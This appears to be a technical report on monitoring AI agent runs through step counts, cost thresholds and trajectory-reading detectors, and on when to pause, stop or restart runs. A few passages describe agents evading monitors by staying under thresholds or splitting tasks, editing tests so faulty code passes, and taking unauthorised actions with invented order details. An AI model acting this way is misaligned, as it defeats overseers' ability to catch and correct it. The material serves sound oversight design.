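Anomalies were also unusually common, making up 62% of the stock-market runs and 64% of the research-writing runs. A program that labeled every run anomalous would therefore have been right more than 60% of the time.

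The paper gives the size of the stock-market dataset as 4,275 runs, but its class counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is almost certainly correct. The dataset covers 525 user prompts, 3 types of system prompt and 3 models, and 525 × 3 × 3 = 4,725. The reported accuracy also fits a test set of 709 runs, which is 15% of 4,725.

This error doesn't affect the results, but the repeated prompts might. Each user prompt appears in about nine runs. If the runs were split at random, most prompts in the test set also appeared in the training set, which makes the test easier than real use.

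The classifier missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without an error or a repeated call. Their step counts, durations and other features resembled those of normal runs.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) tested 25 detectors on a task whose labels don't depend on counts. Groups of agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, and a program compared every action with the known correct answer. About 20% of the 17,180 actions were wrong. The best detector trained on labelled errors reached an AUROC of 0.88, and the best one trained only on correct actions reached 0.70. Language models that judged the actions without examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

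These detectors judged single actions rather than whole runs, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 98%. They still suggest that detection is much harder when the label isn't built from the features. Ma and colleagues note that Pathak and colleagues haven't released their data, so nobody else can check how well the classifier does without the cycles.

### How many flags are right?

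Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and that a monitor catches 60% of bad runs with a false alarm rate of 5%:

1. It flags 6 of the 10 bad runs.
2. It flags 5% of the 990 sound runs, which is about 50.
3. Of the 56 flagged runs, 6 are bad, or about 11%.

This last figure is the *precision*, the share of flagged runs in which something was wrong. The share of all runs in which something is wrong is the *base rate*. With a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the precision is

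dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The table shows how strongly it depends on the base rate when the detection rate is 60%:

| Base rate | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 5% | 39% | 76% |
| 1% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

The second column of precisions is optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer bad runs as well.

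The 60% catch rate is also optimistic for a monitor that uses step counts. If the counts for good and bad runs follow normal curves of equal spread, catching 60% of bad runs with 5% false alarms requires an AUROC of 0.91, far above the 0.716 in SILENT-Bench. With an AUROC of 0.716 and the same false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch 2 of the 10 bad runs, and only about 4% of its flags would be right.

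The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a run is bad by d/f, which is 12 in the first example, so odds of 1 to 99 become 12 to 99. A flag from the weaker step-count monitor multiplies the odds by only 4.

The same flag can therefore be fairly good evidence of a common problem but poor evidence of a rare one. If 20% of an agent's runs fail, then in 1,000 runs the weaker monitor flags 40 of the 200 failures and 40 of the 800 successes, so half of the runs it flags are failures. If 1 run in 1,000 involves an unauthorised action, and such runs are no easier to detect than failures, about 1 in 250 flagged runs will involve one.

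Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Nearly all events an intrusion detector examines are harmless, so its usefulness depends more on its false alarm rate than on its ability to recognise attacks.

Naagarajan and Streif show the effect in their own results. Their best combination of signals had 98% precision in a test where 87% of runs had failed. They calculate that at the same threshold, which has a 10% false alarm rate, precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. Lowering the false alarm rate to 5% would raise these figures to 38% and 10%.

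### Harm at a normal cost

Many harmful actions take few steps. An agent can delete a database with one command, or send a confidential file to the wrong person with one email. A run that includes such an action may be shorter than usual if the agent stops afterwards.

SILENT-Bench has some mild examples. In 66 of its 596 failures, Naagarajan and Streif identified a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, such as a wrong change to the database. In another retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number, item numbers and a gift card that it had made up. The system rejected the request, and the run ended after five steps. If the order number had belonged to another customer, the run could have done damage without taking any longer.

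Unauthorised work can also stay within the usual range. With a median of 20 steps and a threshold of 32, as in the earlier example, an agent could take a dozen extra steps in half of its runs without being flagged. In the mixed group with the same median, it could take about 100 extra steps. It could also split a longer task across several runs.

Cutting corners can even make a run cheaper. An agent that changes a test so that faulty code passes may finish sooner than one that repairs the code.

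Measuring consumption is most useful for detecting attacks or misbehaviour that need a lot of calls, such as the flood of lookups that Forcepoint simulated. An attacker or agent that knows the threshold can stay below it by working more slowly or less thoroughly. A run below the threshold therefore gives little reassurance about what the agent did.

### Detectors that read the steps

Detectors that examine the content of a run can find some problems that don't change its length. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The agent calls the usual number of tools in the usual order, so its step count would look normal.

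TraceAegis learns from past normal runs which tools follow which others, and what has to be true for each sequence to make sense. It then checks the order and meaning of a new run's tool calls. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 in tests on a medical agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. F1 combines precision with the share of abnormal runs that the detector catches, and the best score is 1. TraceAegis also found attacks that a technology company's security testers had staged.

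In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the first wrong step in a run. They created the training and test data by altering good runs, so that exactly half of the runs were bad. The trained model reached an F1 of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without the training, and located the error correctly in 54% of cases. About a third of the bad runs contained added loops or detours, so some of them may have been detectable from their length alone. The paper doesn't compare the model with a step count.

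*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a much smaller neural network to check whether a sequence of steps is coherent and fits the task. It takes about 32 milliseconds per run, compared with 557 for the fastest language-model judge tested. On artificial data, where GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into good runs, its F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94. It also flagged 86% of the runs in a collection of security failures and 92% in a collection of failures by groups of agents. Neither collection contained any normal runs, so flagging every run would have scored 100%.

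The base rate matters as much for these detectors as for a step count. The table estimates from the published results how often each detector flags sound runs, and what its precision would be if only 1% of runs were bad. TraceAegis is missing because its F1 score alone isn't enough for the calculation.

| Detector | Bad runs in the test | Precision in the test | Sound runs flagged | Precision if 1% of runs are bad |
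|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market | 62% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 73% |
| Pathak and colleagues, research writing | 64% | 93% | 12% | 8% |
| Naagarajan and Streif, combined signals | 87% | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| TrajAD | 50% | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Trajectory Guard, artificial data | 46% | 94% | 5% | 15% |

The 73% precision is based on a single false alarm among 271 normal runs. The true false alarm rate could easily be 2%, which would reduce the precision to about a third. The problem with the labels also affects this figure.

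Asking a language model whether a run succeeded isn't reliable either. In the SILENT-Bench test, a 24-billion-parameter model read each transcript and called 99% of the runs failures. The probability it assigned to failure had an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than chance. The model couldn't see the database used to determine whether a run had succeeded, so a model with access to it might do much better.

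The strongest single signal in that test used the internal activations of the agent's model, the numbers it computes while processing text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these just before each action, measured how far they were from the average in successful runs, and used the largest distance as the run's score. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for the step count. It was only 0.624 for failures without any tool error, in a test that combined several sets of runs. Teams that use a model through a provider's API usually can't get these activations.

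A text-based score in the same study compared the wording of a run with that of successful ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. Detectors that read a run's content can also be less accurate on long runs. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to the network's fixed-size summary of each run, which makes long but valid runs look abnormal.

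## What should happen to a run that passes the threshold?

A monitor can't recover the time and money a flagged run has already used, so the response should depend only on what is likely to happen next. Stopping every flagged run is simple, but when faults are rare, most flags are false, and a stopped run may leave its work half done.

### Six responses

| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
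|---|---|---|
| Log it | Costs nothing | The run keeps wasting money |
| Ask a person | Takes a few minutes of somebody's time | The run keeps spending until the person answers |
| Pause and save the state | Delays the work | The waste ends while somebody decides |
| Grant more budget after a progress check | Costs one check | Wastes at most the extension |
| Restart | Loses the progress and may repeat actions | Helps if the run got stuck by chance |
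| Stop | Loses the result and may leave work half done | The waste ends |

A long pause adds to a run's cost because providers keep cached context only for a limited time. In the earlier example, the agent's context grows by 2,000 tokens per step. If it pauses at step 40 and resumes the next morning, reading its 83,000 tokens of context without the cache costs an extra 74,700 fresh-token equivalents, about 30% of what the run had cost until then. Other people may also have changed the files during the pause.

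Stopping a run does little harm if the agent is working on a disposable copy, such as a separate branch of the code, but much more if the agent has moved half of the records in a database or charged a customer without recording the order. Restarting is also risky in those situations, because the new run may charge the customer again.

### When a run is worth continuing

A run should continue while

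p × V > C,

where p is the chance of success from here, V is the value of success and C is the expected further cost.

In this invented example, the 95th percentile is the wrong place to stop a run. A team has records of 1,000 past runs of a job, 50 of which took more than 40 steps, so 40 steps is the 95th percentile. A success is worth $10. The table shows what happened to those 50 runs, which continued until they succeeded or reached a hard limit of 120 steps.

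| Steps | Runs still going at the start | Successes | Chance of success × $10 | Cost of these steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–60 | 50 | 25 | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| 61–80 | 25 | 8 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 81–100 | 17 | 2 | $1.18 | $2.50 |
| 101–120 | 15 | 0 | $0 | $3.00 |

The best stopping point is step 80, which only 1.7% of runs pass. Stopping at step 40 instead would save at most $125 and lose 33 successes worth $330 in total. If a success were worth only $2, continuing past step 40 would never be worth the cost. The right limit therefore depends on how much a success is worth, which a percentile of past step counts does not reflect.

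Looking one row ahead is enough here because the chance of success falls and the cost rises with each row. If a job often succeeds only after a long stretch without results, the team has to compare whole plans, such as running for up to 40 more steps.

Continuing a run is worth more if an unsuccessful run would leave half-finished work to clean up. If that cleanup costs $12, a success is worth $22 instead of $10 because it also avoids the cleanup, and continuing is worthwhile up to step 100.

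A team that has always stopped its runs at step 40 has no data for this table, which is another reason to exempt a random sample of runs from the limit.

### How reliable a flag has to be

*Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) deals with the same problem in business processes, where an alarm leads to an intervention in a case. Its cost model includes the cost of intervening, the benefit of preventing or reducing a bad outcome, and the cost of compensating for unnecessary interventions. On real process logs, a threshold optimized for these costs did better than a fixed one.

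In a simple version for agents, q is the share of flags that are right. A response costs c, saves s if the run is bad and does harm h if the run is sound. It is better than doing nothing if qs > c + (1 − q)h, which means

q > (c + h) / (s + h).

Suppose a stuck run would waste another $50. With some invented costs, the formula gives:

| Response | Cost | Saving if stuck | Harm if sound | Better than nothing above |
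|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent a hint | $0.50 | $25 | $1 | 6% |
| Pause and ask a person | $10 | $45 | $2 | 26% |
| Stop | $0 | $50 | $100 | 67% |

Of these three responses, a hint is best when fewer than about half of the flags are right, and stopping the run is best only when more than 85% are. A monitor whose flags are right 11% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, should therefore send a hint. If the run keeps looping after the hint, it is more likely to be stuck, and a stronger response may be justified.

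### Setting the threshold by review capacity

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) extends this approach to alarms but still assumes that every alarm leads to an intervention, however busy the staff are. If people review the flags, their time may be the main limit on how many flags lead to an intervention.

Suppose a team has 100 runs a day and can review three of them. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about five runs a day, so the backlog grows by about two a day. A threshold at the 97th percentile flags three a day on average, but if flags arrive independently, more than three arrive on 35% of days. The 98th percentile is a sensible choice because more than three arrive on only 14% of days.

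For finished runs, the reviewer can skip the threshold and check the three runs each day with the highest ratios of actual to expected cost. A daily ranking is too slow for runs in progress, so the team needs a default action for flags that nobody has looked at, such as pausing the run. If even the least extreme of the reviewed runs often turn out to be bad, more review time would probably be worthwhile.

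### Experiments with fixed limits

Early results suggested that limits did little harm. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, the runs that solved their task with GPT-4 took a median of 12 steps, and 75% ended within 18. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite the suspicion in *SWE-agent* that a higher budget was unlikely to improve results. They also note that SWE-agent submits its existing edits when it exceeds its budget, which saves some of the unfinished work.

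The length of failed runs is less informative, because it often depends on the limit. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most of its model's failed runs ended at the cost or turn limit, so a higher limit would have raised their average length. *SWE-CI* (2026), which tests long-term code maintenance, found that weaker models tended to use all 20 turns without finishing, while stronger ones finished early.

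Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested turn limits based on past runs. They first ran one agent with three models on 100 bug fixes and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified without a limit. They then set each model's limit at the 75th, 50th or 25th percentile of its turn counts from those runs, and told the agent after every step how many turns it had left. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the change in cost in brackets.

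| Model | No limit | 75th percentile | 50th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 71% (−24%) | 63% (−34%) | 60% (−47%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 65% (−68%) | 52% (−80%) | 26% (−87%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 57% (−38%) | 57% (−49%) | 49% (−63%) |

Gao and Peng recommend setting the limit at the 75th percentile. But they ran each setting only once, and with 100 tasks the solve rate can easily change by several points by chance. That limit could do anything from slightly raising the solve rate to seriously lowering it.

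The savings are also probably smaller in practice, because Gao and Peng turned off caching, which makes long runs look more expensive. *TurnCost* (2026) estimates that ignoring cache discounts overstates the cost of an agent's run about sevenfold on average when caching works almost perfectly. It also finds that the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in log cost, but leaves open whether agents can take fewer turns without succeeding less often.

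In another experiment, the agent started with a lower limit and got one extension if it ran out of turns. Raising the limit from the 50th to the 75th percentile in this way cost 12% to 24% less than a fixed limit at the 75th, with solve rates within two points. Gao and Peng's explanation is that a fixed limit gives easy tasks too many turns. However, both rules stop the agent at the same turn, so an agent that didn't know its limit would behave the same under both. Apart from any effect of chance, the saving must come from what the agent was told about its limit.

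*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) retested a tighter version, in which the limit can be extended from the 25th to the 50th percentile, on two agents with newer models. This version cut costs by 41% but lowered the solve rate by 10.7 points. That agrees fairly well with the original experiment, where the same version's solve rate was 5 to 11 points lower than that of agents without a limit.

### Stopping on evidence from the run

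Guo and colleagues' own method, EET, uses similar past work to decide when to stop a run. For each new task, it retrieves the most similar summary of a successful fix from a separate set of 207 tasks. After every code change or test run, the agent rates its confidence that the fix is sufficient, and it stops if the rating is high enough. With agents that write several candidate fixes, EET also stops the search when a candidate's rating is very low.

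EET stopped about 11% of tasks early. Across three agents with two models each, it reduced costs by 19% to 55%, and the solve rate never fell by more than 0.2 points. When Guo and colleagues removed the past cases from one agent but kept the early stopping, its solve rate fell by 10.4 points, so the agent's confidence alone was a poor reason to stop. Part of EET's saving comes from ending runs whose work is already done, which a threshold on consumption can't do.

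Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, use past step counts to trigger a review instead of a stop:

1. The threshold is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of the steps in successful past runs on the same project.
2. If a run passes it, or shows repeated or frequent errors, a language model reads a digest of the recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.
3. If the model is confident that it is, the agent gets a message that suggests a different approach.
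4. If the agent gets stuck again, the run ends.

A run can also end without the model's agreement if it reaches 2.5 times the threshold and shows repeated edits, many errors and a recurring failure all at once.

Li and colleagues have good reason for this caution. In their preliminary tests, 36 of 50 successful runs repeated an earlier error, so stopping at the first repeated error would have ended most of the successful runs.

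When used alone with Claude Code on 277 tasks, this safeguard cut costs by 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The solve rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. Each project had about 46 tasks, and its 11 to 13 reviews led to four or five messages and fewer than two stops, so most reviews led to no action.

In one case, the agent had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the message, it ran the tests and finished in 31 steps. A run without the safeguard took 42 steps. This is only one pair of runs, so the difference could be chance.

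### When a restart is better than waiting

Let X be the number of steps a fresh attempt needs and F(t) the probability that it succeeds within t steps. If every attempt ends at step t at the latest and a new one follows until one succeeds, the average number of steps per success is

E[min(X, t)] / F(t).

The numerator is the average length of an attempt, and 1/F(t) is the average number of attempts.

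Suppose 90% of attempts succeed in 20 steps and the other 10% loop until a hard limit of 500. Waiting for the limit before restarting takes an average of (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500)/0.9 = 76 steps per success. Restarting any attempt that reaches step 40 reduces the average to 24.

Without such stuck runs, the benefit of restarting depends on how much longer a late run will take, which depends on the tail of the distribution. If step counts are log-normal with a median of 20 and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, restarting at step 32 raises the average from 20.9 to 21.8 steps. If the geometric standard deviation is 3, restarting at step 25 lowers the average from 36.6 to 29.7 steps.

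Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed in 1993 that restarting a randomised algorithm at a single fixed cutoff is optimal if the distribution of its running times is known. If it isn't, cutoffs in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. In 2000, Carla Gomes and colleagues described search programs that usually solved a problem quickly but sometimes took far longer on the same problem, and found that frequent restarts avoided the long runs.

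A heavy tail justifies restarting an agent only if it appears in repeats of the same task. A mixed group of runs has a heavy tail mainly because the tasks differ, and a hard task is still hard after a restart. Smékal's repeats had a spread of only 1.34, so being late is a weak reason to restart an agent, and evidence of a loop is a much better one.

The attempts also have to be independent. A new run may start with half-edited files or misleading notes, and the same model may misread the task again. When Gao and Peng repeated one bug fix ten times without a limit, the agent succeeded four times. At that rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. Restarting only adds cost if the model can never solve the task.

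The stopping rule changes if the team can restart the job. Suppose a fresh run of the $10 job has a 95% chance of success and costs $1.50 on average, so it is worth $8 after costs. Success in the current run is then worth only $2 more than starting again. At step 40, a 50% chance of gaining that $2 doesn't justify spending $1.50 to continue, so the team should restart.

A run's growing context is another reason to restart it. In the earlier example with caching, steps 41 to 60 cost 2.8 times as much as the first 20 steps of a new run.

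### Whether to tell the agent its limit

Gao and Peng estimated the effect of their reminders by counting how many successful runs without a limit had finished by each cutoff. At the 25th percentile, Claude would have solved 24% of tasks without reminders, compared with 60% with them. This is a reasonable estimate, because an agent that doesn't know about a limit can't hurry to finish before it, and so behaves the same until it is stopped. However, the estimate counts every interrupted run as a failure, even if the agent's edits had already fixed the bug.

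*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents could use at most 120 commands, and without a running count they tended to use them all on exploring and submit nothing.

Nabi and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment whether telling a model its budget helps, and found no benefit. They gave a small open model, qwen3-coder-30B, 136 short Python programs to repair, four times in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. One group of capped runs got a sentence stating the budget, and another got a placebo sentence of similar length saying the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

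| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap lowered the score by 20 points and reduced the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Compared with no sentence, stating the budget seemed to help by 4.4 points and a placebo sentence helped by 7.2. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the placebo (95% interval for the difference: −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points worse with a tighter cap. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message.

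Both results may be right. The programs were so short that the agent had little exploration to cut back, and an agent can count turns much more easily than tokens. Nabi and colleagues suggest testing limits on the number of turns. Gao and Peng did not use a placebo, but an irrelevant sentence probably would not explain a 36-point gap.

A limit based on pooled runs can be too low for some tasks to start. Nabi and colleagues had planned to set their caps at percentiles of past token use, but the medium cap was too low for even a first call on 7 of 11 trial tasks in one set. They based the caps on the number of tokens used in one attempt instead.

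Telling an agent its limits may not be enough to keep it within them. In *CodeClash* (2025), agents saw their step count, their spending and both limits, but some models still often used all 30 turns. They almost never reached the $1 cost limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) found that small models struggled to succeed within a budget even when they saw how much was left. Training that penalised overspending helped considerably, including with budgets the models hadn't seen in training.

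Telling an agent its limit also changes the baseline. In Gao and Peng's comparison of two rules with the same final limit, agents that started with a lower limit took 9% to 15% fewer turns. A team should therefore record the stated limit with every run and treat a change in it like a change of harness. If the team regularly recalculates the limit from runs in which the agent knew the old one, the limit may shrink even if no runs are interrupted. A practical compromise is to tell the agent its hard limit but not the threshold that triggers a review.

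### Microsoft's per-run control

Microsoft's TokenOps checks a run before every model call. A thin layer of software around the model reads the run's spending from a record that all its agents share, then allows, changes or refuses the call. Ten policies cover different problems:

- At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has.
- If the next call could exceed the budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or halts the run.
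- If the same action keeps producing the same result, the agent gets a correction, and the run halts if the repetition continues.
- At the full budget or a maximum number of calls, the run halts until an operator resumes it.

TokenOps tries the milder measures first because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage that TokenOps is meant to prevent. Microsoft keeps language models out of these decisions because it doesn't want the system under control to decide whether to stop itself. Li and colleagues instead use the agent's own model as the reviewer. A fixed rule is easier to predict, but a model may be better at distinguishing a difficult task from a loop.

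Reading the shared record before every call adds a small delay, so by default TokenOps checks a local copy and updates the shared record just after the call. As a result, agents working in parallel can briefly overspend.

The thresholds are set by hand, but a team could base them on its baselines, with a separate budget for each comparison group. In Microsoft's own test of 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents per run, and runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft didn't report whether the answers were correct, so some of the saving may have come from worse work.
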